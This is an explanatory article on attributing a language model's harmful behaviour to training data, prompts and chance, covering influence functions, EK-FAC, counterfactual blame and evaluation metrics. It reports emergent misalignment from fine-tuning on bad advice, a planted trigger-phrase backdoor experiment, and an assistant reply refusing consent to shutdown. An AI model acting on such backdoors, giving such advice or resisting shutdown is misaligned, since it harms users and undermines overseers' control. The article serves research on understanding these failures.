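# Assigning responsibility for harmful model behaviour across training data and inputs

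## Background: training examples, prompts and causes

When a language model gives a harmful answer, the causes include the text that developers first trained the model on, the later training that shaped it as an assistant, the user's prompt, and chance. Assigning responsibility for the answer means working out which of these mattered, how much each mattered, and whether anybody is at fault. Methods of training data attribution are relevant to the first two questions because they score training examples by their effect on a chosen behaviour of the model. Whether these scores can be read as shares of blame depends on what they measure and on what counts as a share of blame.

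### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the function. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that follows. The loss measures the mismatch. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

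The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training moves every weight a small distance against its slope, takes the next batch of examples, and repeats. In the simplest version, with θ for the weights, η for the step size (the learning rate) and L for the average loss on the batch, one step is

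θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old).

This training procedure does not record each example's effect on the weights separately. An example adds its gradient to one step, and the next step starts from weights that all the earlier examples have already shifted, so by the end of the run their contributions have mixed. Finding out what a single example did therefore requires either retraining the model without it or estimating the result of doing so with influence functions.

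Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with the replies that the developers want. Companies use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and their customers use it to specialise the assistant further. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but the prompt, which is the text the model receives, varies. Software draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If a harmful opening has a probability of 0.1, about one in ten people who type the same question will get it.

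### The running case: bad career advice

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including career development, and then write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not, so the content of the advice caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself.

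OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how GPT-4o's answers changed after fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned model's list began with robbing a bank.

The career version is the most useful for questions of attribution, because Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, scored its examples one by one. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an openly released model with seven billion weights that had already had some training as an assistant, on 5,900 of the bad career answers. The model went through the set once, in batches of 16, for about 369 steps. Only the words of the reply counted towards the loss. In one example, a customer service worker in Seattle asks how to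 explain a three-year gap in her career, and the reply tells her to claim that she was working undercover for an intelligence agency. Other examples are much milder, such as one in which a software engineer with 14 years' experience asks for advanced courses in project management and is recommended a beginner's course.

To measure how misaligned the fine-tuned model was, Paulo and colleagues asked it 44 questions and sampled ten answers to each. Some questions ask for the model's opinions, some for everyday advice, and some describe an emergency such as a pan of burning oil. A second model, Qwen 3 32B, graded every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and anything below 3 counted as misaligned. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, whereas more than 95% of the original model's answers were aligned. The percentage depends on the judge and the cut-off, though Paulo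 and colleagues report that their results are qualitatively the same with a somewhat higher or lower cut-off. It also covers only what the model wrote, and nobody acted on the answers.

The 5,900 examples are only part of the explanation. The leading account is that pretraining gives a model representations of many kinds of character, including villains, and that training on bad advice strengthens the villainous ones. Wang and colleagues support this account with experiments on the model's internal activity. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such representations back to web documents and found recurring stories of villains and domination. When they fine-tuned models directly on those documents, the models did not reliably become misaligned, but misalignment did follow when they rewrote the same content as instructions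 and responses. The form of the training text therefore matters as well as its subject.

How badly the model behaves also depends on the question it is asked. Paulo and colleagues found the highest rates on questions about safety and harm, which most resemble requests for advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helps to predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards. Something about the eventual harm is therefore already present in the model before it is trained on any bad career advice.

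### Counterfactuals, necessity and sufficiency

A counterfactual is what would have happened if some stated thing had been different. For example, if a commuter who missed her train by a minute had left home five minutes earlier, she would have caught it. The change must be stated precisely, because "if she had not left when she did" could mean that she left earlier, left later, or stayed home. Similarly, for a model fine-tuned on bad advice, "without the bad advice" could mean no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on good advice instead, or fine-tuning on what remains of the dataset after part of it is deleted.

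A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. If a visitor slips on an icy step that the owner of the house had not salted, and salt would have kept him from slipping, the owner's omission is a but-for cause of the fall. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* describes this test as the one most widely used for causal contribution, and reports the complaint that it counts too many factors as causes, or too few, or both. It counts too many because the visitor's decision to call that morning also passes. It counts too few when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. If two neighbours leave hoses running, and either hose alone would have flooded the cellar, neither hose passes, because the cellar would have flooded without it. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, consider the test inadequate for this sort of reason. They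 would count a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, and by that standard both hoses qualify.

Necessity and sufficiency are easiest to see for kinds of outcome. A factor is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. Oxygen is necessary for a candle to burn but not sufficient, because oxygen alone does not light the candle. In a room that has only electric lamps, cutting the mains at night is sufficient for darkness but not necessary, because the bulbs may also fail. A factor that is not necessary in general can still be a but-for cause on a particular occasion. If somebody cuts the mains at nine while the bulbs are working, that act is a but-for cause of the darkness, because the room would otherwise have stayed lit at that time.

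Suppose the fine-tuned OLMo model answers the request for quick money with a plan for fraud. The prompt is a but-for cause of that answer, since a question about hangovers would have produced a different one. But the prompt is not sufficient, because the original model would very probably have given an acceptable answer to the same words. Together, the 5,900 examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from under 5% to about 45%, so most such answers would not have occurred without them. The examples are not sufficient either, because more than half of the fine-tuned model's answers are not labelled misaligned.

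The case for calling a single piece of career advice a cause is much weaker. Paulo and colleagues deleted a random fifth of the training set and the rate of harmful answers barely changed, so it is unlikely that any one ordinary example was needed. Random sampling makes the question harder, because the same weights and prompt may produce a harmless answer on the next draw. We can therefore usually give only a probability that this answer would have occurred without the advice about the intelligence agency.

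### Cause, contribution and blame

The question "Who is responsible?" combines three questions: what caused the output, how much each cause contributed, and who is to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern separate these in *Responsibility and Blame*, using an election as an example. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0 or by 6 to 5, every vote for her is a cause of the victory under their definition. But each supporter is less responsible for the 11–0 win, because five others would have had to switch before any single vote became decisive, whereas at 6 to 5 any one supporter could have reversed the result alone. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility as 1 divided by one more than the number of switches needed, so each supporter's degree is 1 in the 6–5 win and 1/6 in the 11–0 win. These degrees need not sum to 1, and in the 6–5 win they add up to 6.

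In the same scheme, blame depends on what the agent knew. It is the degree of responsibility the agent ought to have expected, averaged over the situations the agent thought possible. A novelist whose villain ended up in a pretraining corpus may have made some small difference to a model's later misbehaviour, but she had no reason to expect it. A contractor who wrote the bad career answers to sabotage an assistant would have expected the harm and so would be more to blame, even if an attribution method gave both texts the same score.

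A person can also cause harm without being to blame for it. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) discuss marksmen whose shot causes a death. If the victim would otherwise have endangered the marksmen or their colleagues, the shot may have been reasonable, and then the marksmen are causally responsible but not to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, and people often have to answer for harm that others caused. Modern law also places responsibility only on persons and on institutions such as companies and states. A training example can contribute much or little to a harm, but any blame must fall on somebody who wrote, collected, chose or failed to check it.

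### From scores to shares

The literature on attribution has long mixed the vocabulary of all three questions. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the field's aim as determining "how to apportion credit (and blame)" for a model's behaviour among its training instances. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the training entity as "the source responsible for these behaviors", and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for the examples "most responsible" for an undesirable reply. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) calls data attribution the problem of deciding which examples "were responsible for a given prediction". *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) asks which of a model's own practice answers taught it a planted behaviour, and how anyone could tell that such an attribution is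 real.

In most of this work, "responsible" means only "causally important", and the methods deliver less than the word suggests. Li and colleagues define the output of their method as a ranked list. A ranking puts one example above another without showing how far above, and it gives no total to divide among the examples. Deng and colleagues describe numerical scores, which are negative for examples that work against the behaviour. If three examples score +6, +6 and −2, dividing each score by the total of 10 gives 60%, 60% and −20%, and it is unclear what a −20% share in a harm would mean.

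Some organisations still want to assign shares to individual sources, because they have money to divide. STIM, the Swedish music rights society, licenses songs to AI companies and divides the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence. It plans to divide payment for the music a model later generates according to how much particular works influenced the output, using a technique it describes as relatively new and untested. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) frames attribution as a but-for test of which sources shaped an output "such that removing them would have changed the result", and applies it to both training data and documents that a system retrieves while it answers. However, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents an attribution method for image generators, warns that scores alone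 do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

The problem is to say when a list of scores supports a statement such as "this source is 30% responsible", which can mean several things. In the career experiment, about 198 of the 440 answers were misaligned, and 30% of those is about 59. The statement could mean that the model would have given about 59 fewer misaligned answers without the source, or that the source played a part in about 59 of them, some of which would have occurred anyway. It could also mean that the source's share is 30% under a rule that divides 100% among all the causes, or that there is a 30% probability that one particular answer would not have occurred without the source. The same source can be 30% responsible on one reading and close to 0% on another, and the scores alone do not establish which one is meant.

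Epidemiologists face the same problem when they attribute disease to exposures. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* that the usual evidence about a smoker who also worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer is a few disease rates, and that separate but-for calculations for the two exposures can add up to well over 100%. The field has argued for decades about which statements such rates can support. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes courts that already rely on the field's measures to decide whether a product caused a particular patient's illness.

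## Influence: what the score of a training example measures

The direct way to find out what one training example did is to remove it, train the model again, and compare. The leave-one-out effect is the difference in a chosen behaviour between the two models. Write B(θ) for the behaviour, which must be a number that depends on the weights θ, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular reply. If θ̂ stands for the weights after training on all n examples, and θ̂₋z for the weights after training on all of them except z, the leave-one-out effect of z is

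B(θ̂₋z) − B(θ̂).

A negative effect means the reply became less likely without z, so z had supported it. Measuring this for every example in the career dataset would take 5,900 more fine-tuning runs, and measuring it for every document in a pretraining corpus is infeasible. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought them into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

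### Deriving the influence function

The derivation treats removal as the end of a gradual change. Each example normally has a weight of 1/n in the average loss. Now give z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Setting ε to 0 gives the original training, setting it to 1/n adds a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/n cancels z altogether. For every ε there is a best setting of the weights, θ̂(ε). The influence function gives the speed at which this optimum moves as ε leaves zero.

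Assume for now that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. At the lowest point every slope is zero. With L for the average loss over all n examples, this means

∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

The equation holds for every ε, so its left side stays at zero as ε changes, and the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that derivative is

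H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives of L. Its entries record how each slope changes as each weight changes, so it describes the curvature of the bowl. Solving for the movement of the optimum gives dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂). The behaviour changes because the weights change, so the last step multiplies this movement by the gradient of the behaviour:

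I(z) = dB/dε = −∇B(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The right-hand factor, the gradient of the loss on z, measures how strongly z would still change the finished model's weights. It is large when the model fits z badly and close to zero when the model fits z well. The inverse Hessian in the middle converts this gradient into a change in the weights. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The weights move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would raise the loss on many other examples, and they move far where the loss is nearly flat. The left-hand factor, the gradient of the behaviour, picks out the part of the change that affects B. An example can change the weights a great deal and still have a score of zero if B does not depend on the weights it changes.

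Removing a training example z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is −I(z)/n. The meaning of the sign depends on the behaviour being measured. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the loss on a test example, so a positive score means that the training example makes the model worse on that test example. If the behaviour is the log-probability of a harmful reply, a positive score means that the training example makes the reply more likely.

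### A worked example: the mean of five numbers

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and always predicts that number. We train it on the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 with the loss ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 2. We take the behaviour to be θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The loss has curvature 1 everywhere, so H = 1. The gradient of the loss on a number x is θ − x, which is 1 for each 1 and −4 for the 6. The influence is therefore +4 for the 6 and −1 for each 1.

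Removing the 6 changes its weight by −1/5, so the estimated effect is 4 × (−1/5) = −0.8. The mean of the remaining numbers is 1, so the true leave-one-out effect is −1.

The estimate is too small because it assumes that the optimum changes linearly with the weight on the 6. With an extra weight ε on the 6, the optimum is (2 + 6ε)/(1 + ε). The slope of this curve is 4 at ε = 0 and rises to 6.25 at ε = −0.2, where the 6 is completely removed, because the 6 contributes part of the resistance and that part shrinks with its weight. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true effect, so the error is 20% with five numbers and less than 0.02% with 5,900.

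Even in a large dataset, the sum of individual examples' scores may not equal the effect of removing those examples together, because a group can be a large part of the dataset. In a dataset of four 1s and one 6, the mean is 2, and removing a single 1 has an estimated effect of +0.2. Adding the four estimates predicts that removing all the 1s would raise the mean by 0.8. It would actually rise by 4, because only the 6 would be left.

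### Why the scores sum to zero

The five influence scores in the example are +4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and their sum is zero. This follows from the derivation. At the optimum of an unregularised loss (one with no added penalty on the size of the weights), the average gradient is zero, so the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Every score multiplies one of these gradients by the same factor, −∇BᵀH⁻¹, and therefore

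Σ I(zᵢ) = −∇Bᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) = 0.

Intuitively, adding the same extra weight to every example multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which doesn't move its lowest point. The model therefore doesn't change, so the scores must sum to zero.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read the scores as shares of blame, because dividing each score by the total means dividing by zero. If we drop the negative scores first, the 6 gets 100% of the responsibility for the mean. If we ignore the signs, the 6 gets 50% and each 1 gets 12.5%, although the 1s were holding the mean down. Yet the 6 supplies 6 of the 10 units in the sum, or 60%. We can't work out that figure from the scores alone. Adding 10 to every number leaves all five scores unchanged, but it raises the mean to 12 and reduces the largest number's share of the sum to 16/60, or 27%. The scores measure how far each number pulls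 the mean away from the value the other numbers would give, and they don't measure how high the mean is.

If all five numbers were 6, the mean would be 6 and every score would be zero. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) derives the general rule that influence is the product of the model's sensitivity to an example's target and the residual, which is the gap between the target and the model's prediction. An example that the model fits exactly therefore has zero influence, even if changing its target would change the predictions a lot. Suppose that fine-tuning on the career dataset had reached an optimum and that all 5,900 answers contributed equally to misalignment. Their scores would be equal and sum to zero, so each would be zero. No answer would appear to have contributed, although the dataset as a whole made misaligned answers far more common.

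In practice, a language model's scores rarely sum to exactly zero. Some losses include a separate penalty on large weights, whose gradient offsets part of the examples' gradients at the optimum. More importantly, fine-tuning usually stops before it reaches an optimum, as it did in the career experiment after a single pass through the data. The leftover gradient then gives the scores a nonzero total, but this total is the wrong one for apportioning harm. Divided by n, it predicts how the behaviour would change if training continued to the optimum, not how the training that has already happened caused the harm.

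Such a total can also be small and unstable. Suppose five examples had scores of +4.1, −1, −1, −1 and −1. The total would be 0.1, so the first example's share would be 4,100%. If its score were 3.9 instead, the total would be −0.1 and its share would be −3,900%.

Other attribution methods do have a meaningful total. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced TracIn, which follows the training run instead of examining its endpoint. In its idealised form, training uses one example per step, and each example gets credit for the change in a test example's loss during its own steps. These credits add up to the total reduction in that loss over the run. Real training processes examples in batches, and the paper concedes that there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its members. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language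 Model Pretraining* (2026) defines example scores that do sum to the score of the batch, which measures how much closer one step brought the weights to a reference setting. But each example's score then depends on which other examples happened to be in its batch. A method can therefore produce parts that add up to a whole, though the whole may be a reduction in loss or a movement of the weights instead of a number of harmful answers, and the method has to adopt some rule for dividing joint effects. (Data Shapley, which averages an example's added effect over many subsets of the data, is the best-known such rule.)

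### Networks that have not reached an optimum

The derivation assumed that the loss has a single lowest point and that training had reached it. Neither assumption holds for a large neural network. The network has more weights than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well, the loss surface is flat in some directions, and H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting, at a point where the surface can curve downwards in some directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

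Researchers usually make two repairs. They replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian G, which is computed as if the model's outputs changed linearly with the weights and so never has negative curvature. They also add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, called damping. The score becomes −∇Bᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where I is the identity matrix. In the example of the mean, setting λ = 1 would halve the influence of the 6 from 4 to 2, and the estimated effect of removing it from −0.8 to −0.4. With many weights, damping can also change the ranking of training examples, because it reduces movement in flat directions far more than in steep ones.

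Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula estimates. They split its disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch may arrive at a different optimum from retraining that starts at the finished weights.
2. Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones, which ordinary retraining does not.
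3. If the original run stopped early, retraining from its endpoint also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula follows a straight line instead of the true curve.
5. Software solves the equation involving the Hessian only approximately.

The first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement in neural networks, on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. Bae and colleagues call these parts gaps rather than errors because each is a difference between two questions, not a mistake in answering one.

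They then defined what the formula does measure, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. It is based on starting from the finished model and finding new weights that raise the loss on z while keeping both the model's predictions on the training data and the weights themselves close to their current values. For the losses in common use, keeping the predictions close amounts to training on the same inputs with the model's own predictions as the targets. The finished model is by construction the best solution before z's weighting in the loss changes, so the original training need not have converged.

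In one comparison, Bae and colleagues trained five image classifiers on handwritten digits and deleted randomly chosen examples one at a time. The influence estimates correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with the change in test loss under the response function. The correlations were −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch and −0.28 to 0.51 with retraining from the finished weights. Later work has largely treated influence scores as estimates of the response function rather than of retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the repaired formula as the exact influence on a different object, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its scores for groups of examples against the response function rather than retraining.

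The new reading justifies the formula, but it changes what an investigator may conclude. An investigator may want to know whether the model would have recommended fraud if the advice about the intelligence agency had never been in the dataset. The response function instead describes whether the finished model would recommend fraud less often if somebody edited it to be slightly worse at reproducing that advice, while keeping its other answers roughly the same. The two answers may coincide, but close agreement between influence scores and the response function cannot show that they do. The response function also leaves out any effects the example had early in training that later steps built on.

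### Computing scores for a language model

Even the repaired formula is impractical to compute exactly for a large model, because it needs the inverse of the Hessian, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to make the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion weights.

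EK-FAC ignores the interactions between different layers of the network, which splits one matrix into a separate block for each layer. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is a product of two shorter lists, which are the signals entering the layer and the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. EK-FAC treats these lists as statistically independent, so it can describe each block with one table for the inputs and one for the output slopes. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, the full block would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two tables together have 272 million.

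The tables supply a set of directions in which to measure curvature. The eigenvalue correction then re-estimates the curvature along each direction from the model's gradients, instead of relying on the independence assumption again. Inverting the matrix then only requires dividing by the curvature plus λ in each direction.

Software saves more work by multiplying the gradient of the behaviour by the inverse Hessian once, storing the result, and comparing it with the gradient of each training example in turn. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC much faster than the older iterative method, which can need thousands of steps, and about as accurate. Computing a gradient for every document would still take as much computation as pretraining the model again, so they searched only a fraction of the corpus. They also measured influence only through the weights of the multilayer perceptron layers and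 treated the attention layers as fixed.

One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 52 billion weights, the highest-scoring training text was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal talks with its crew before a dangerous departure. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. A fine-tuned assistant had written the reply, but the scores describe the pretrained model, so they don't measure what fine-tuning contributed. The behaviour measured was the log-probability of that exact reply, which is narrower than a general tendency to resist shutdown.

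EK-FAC also lets researchers split a score by layer and by token, and the parts sum to the score for the whole text. Grosse and colleagues warn that a token's part of the score does not measure that token's effect. The gradient at one position depends on the text around it, so if the model gathers information about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may receive the sentence's score. They also expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of the network during training, and leave open how well the response function captures the training effects that people want to understand.

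### The choices behind a score

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that when two attribution methods rank the same examples differently, they are often estimating different things, although researchers usually suspect that one of them is a poor approximation. On their account, an example's influence is defined only once someone has specified the behaviour to be explained, the intervention on the example, and the counterfactual training process, meaning the procedure that turns the intervention into a new model. Influence is then the average change in the behaviour over any randomness in training or evaluation.

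Each of these choices has several options in the career experiment. The behaviour could be the log-probability of one reply that recommends fraud, or the share of the 440 answers that the judge grades below 3. The intervention could delete a piece of bad advice, reduce its weight, or replace it with good advice. The training process could be a full repeat of fine-tuning, a few more steps from the finished weights, or the response function of Bae and colleagues.

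Li and colleagues tested whether these choices matter when approximation error doesn't interfere, using logistic regression, a model simple enough for precise calculation. It classifies an input by weighted sums of its features, and with a small penalty on the weights it has a single optimum. They trained it on 20,000 images of clothing, ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 queries, and varied one choice at a time. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, and −1 for the reverse order.

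| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss on the query against a "soft margin", which is a rescaling of the loss | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss against the correct class's lead over its nearest rival | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss against the raw score of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal against an extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal against an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
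| Training process | One further training step against five | 0.957 |
| Training process | One further step against the inverse-Hessian formula | 0.043 |

A τ of 0.408 means that the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Loss and raw score can disagree this much because a training image may raise the correct class's score but raise another class's score even more. The comparisons of behaviours and interventions use exactly computed effects, so a better approximation could not remove the disagreement. The last row is weaker evidence because it compares an exact training step with a damped linear estimate, so some of the disagreement may be approximation error. But the two procedures do measure different things, since a single step ignores how the other training examples limit the change in the model.

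Two measures of influence can rank training examples identically and still assign them different shares of responsibility. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.10, removing one example lowers it to 0.01, and removing another instead lowers it to 0.05. The first example accounts for 64% of the two effects combined if influence is measured by the fall in probability, but 77% if it is measured by the fall in log-probability. The data give no reason to prefer either scale.

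The choice of behaviour matters just as much for language models. Li and colleagues took 5,000 science questions with explained answers, gave 500 of them a wrong final answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the full set. They then tested whether attribution methods ranked the corrupted examples near the top, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.1. When the behaviour was the model's score for its final answer, or that answer's lead over the alternatives, the methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers. When it was the loss on the explanation, they scored only 0.11 to 0.13. For the mismatched explanations the pattern reversed: one gradient-based method scored 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and 0.242 with the answer's lead. The model and data were the same throughout, so which examples looked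 responsible depended on the behaviour the investigators chose to measure.

When the choice fits the harm, the scores can find real causes. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context, and the fine-tuned model did so 80.9% of the time. When they removed the tenth of the data that TracIn ranked highest for the final answer and retrained the model, the rate fell to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% they got by removing all the planted examples. This is evidence that the removed examples together caused most of the wrong answers, but it does not show how to divide the fall of about 76 points among them.

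### When the model collects its own training data

So far, we have assumed that removing one example leaves the others unchanged. This holds for the career dataset, which was complete before fine-tuning began, but not for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives rewards for them, and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded ones. An early answer changes the model, which then produces the later answers it learns from.

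Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two counterfactuals that are identical for a fixed dataset. Replay reduces the weight of one experience and then gives the altered learner the same later experiences as before. Recollection also reduces the weight, but lets the altered learner act again, so it collects different data. Rege proves that the effect under recollection equals the average effect under replay plus a correction for the change in later experiences. Methods designed for fixed datasets omit this correction.

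The correction can reverse the sign. In Rege's proof, a learner chooses between two options, A and B, in each of two rounds. It starts with a 1/4 probability of choosing A, chooses it, receives a reward, and raises the probability to 1/2. In the second round, A always gives a reward and B nearly always does. The behaviour is the final probability of choosing A, and the question is how that probability would change if the first reward counted for slightly more.

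The learner's update rule takes smaller steps after rewards for likely choices and larger steps after rewards for unlikely ones. Under replay, the second choice stays as it was. If it was A, the extra weight on the first reward has already made A likelier, so the second reward adds less to it. If it was B, the extra weight has made B less likely, so the reward for B pulls the learner further from A. In both cases, a large enough learning rate leaves A less likely at the end than it would have been without the extra weight. Under recollection, the extra weight also makes the learner more likely to choose A in the second round, which outweighs these effects. With a learning rate of 2 in the second round and a 99% chance that B pays, Rege's formulas give the first reward an influence of about −0.018 under replay and +0.25 under recollection.

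The reversal occurs only when training steps are large. Rege shows that the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that no choice becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible, so replay may be adequate for a short and cautious training run. For longer runs, whether the records are enough depends on how the model affects its later data. If it does so only through its own choices, and the investigator knows the probabilities of those choices, the investigator can reweight the recorded data to estimate what data the altered learner would have encountered. This could describe training in which the developers fix the prompts and the grader in advance. If the model also affects which prompts arrive or how people reward its answers, and nobody knows how, the records are not enough. Rege constructs pairs of environments that generate the same data with the same probabilities, but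 in which reducing the weight of the same experience has different effects.

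## Accuracy: how well influence scores predict retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would behave if it were retrained on different data. This prediction may be wrong regardless of which counterfactual is the right one for assigning blame, and researchers can test it by retraining the model on that data.

### How researchers test a score

Comparing each score with the leave-one-out effect it estimates seldom works as a test for large models, because removing one example among thousands changes the behaviour very little, while two training runs on identical data differ by chance. *RL-IF* (2026), which covers attribution for models trained by reinforcement learning, describes the effects of single examples as too noisy to check reliably and also tests groups of examples.

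In a remove-and-retrain test, researchers delete the examples with the highest influence scores, retrain the model, and measure the behaviour. They repeat this with the same number of randomly chosen examples, because deleting any examples may change the model. The scores pass only if deleting the high-scoring examples changes the behaviour more than deleting the random ones.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores over the whole dataset. Researchers draw many random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For each subset they add up the scores of the examples in it,

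g(S) = Σ sᵢ over all i in S,

and the LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the behaviours of the retrained models. Like Kendall's τ, Spearman correlation compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the behaviour for each subset as an average over the randomness of training, so that a lucky run counts for less.

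Scores can have a high LDS and still be the wrong size, because the LDS uses only ranks. Suppose the scores predict that three removals will lower the probability of a harmful reply by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, but retraining lowers it by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. The order is right, so the LDS is 1, but the predictions are too small by a factor of 10 to 20. The LDS also evaluates only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that such sums can discard the joint effects of examples, which a direct prediction for the whole subset would keep.

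The LDS requires hundreds of retrainings, so for large models researchers use substitutes that take less compute. One is the tail-patch test, which trains the finished model a little further on the top-ranked examples and measures how the behaviour changes. *LoRIF* (2026) found that this test and the LDS rank attribution methods in nearly the same order, with one exception. However, the test measures the effect of adding examples, not removing them.

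Retrieval tests need no retraining after scoring. Researchers plant training examples that teach the model something new, or identify existing examples that must have taught it something it learned, and count how many of them the method ranks near the top. This shows whether the method finds the right examples, but not whether it predicts how much they affected the model.

### Near-exact predictions for a single model

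The best results on the LDS come from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, who began by changing the question. Most attribution methods predict how newly trained models would behave on average if the data were different. If f is the behaviour of one such model and f̂ is the prediction, the expected squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

The variance comes from chance in training, so no method can reduce it while training remains random. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate it by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, and then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. That is closer to what an investigator wants to know about a harmful answer, since the answer came from one model.

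MAGIC calculates influence for the training run that actually took place, without assuming that it reached an optimum. Give each example a weight wᵢ, which is normally 1, and let f(w) be the behaviour of the model after training with those weights. If R is the set of removed examples, the prediction is

f̂ = f(1, …, 1) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ over all i in R.

Software computes the exact derivatives by working backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step it calculates how the final behaviour depends on the model's state, and how that state depends on the weights of the examples in the batch.

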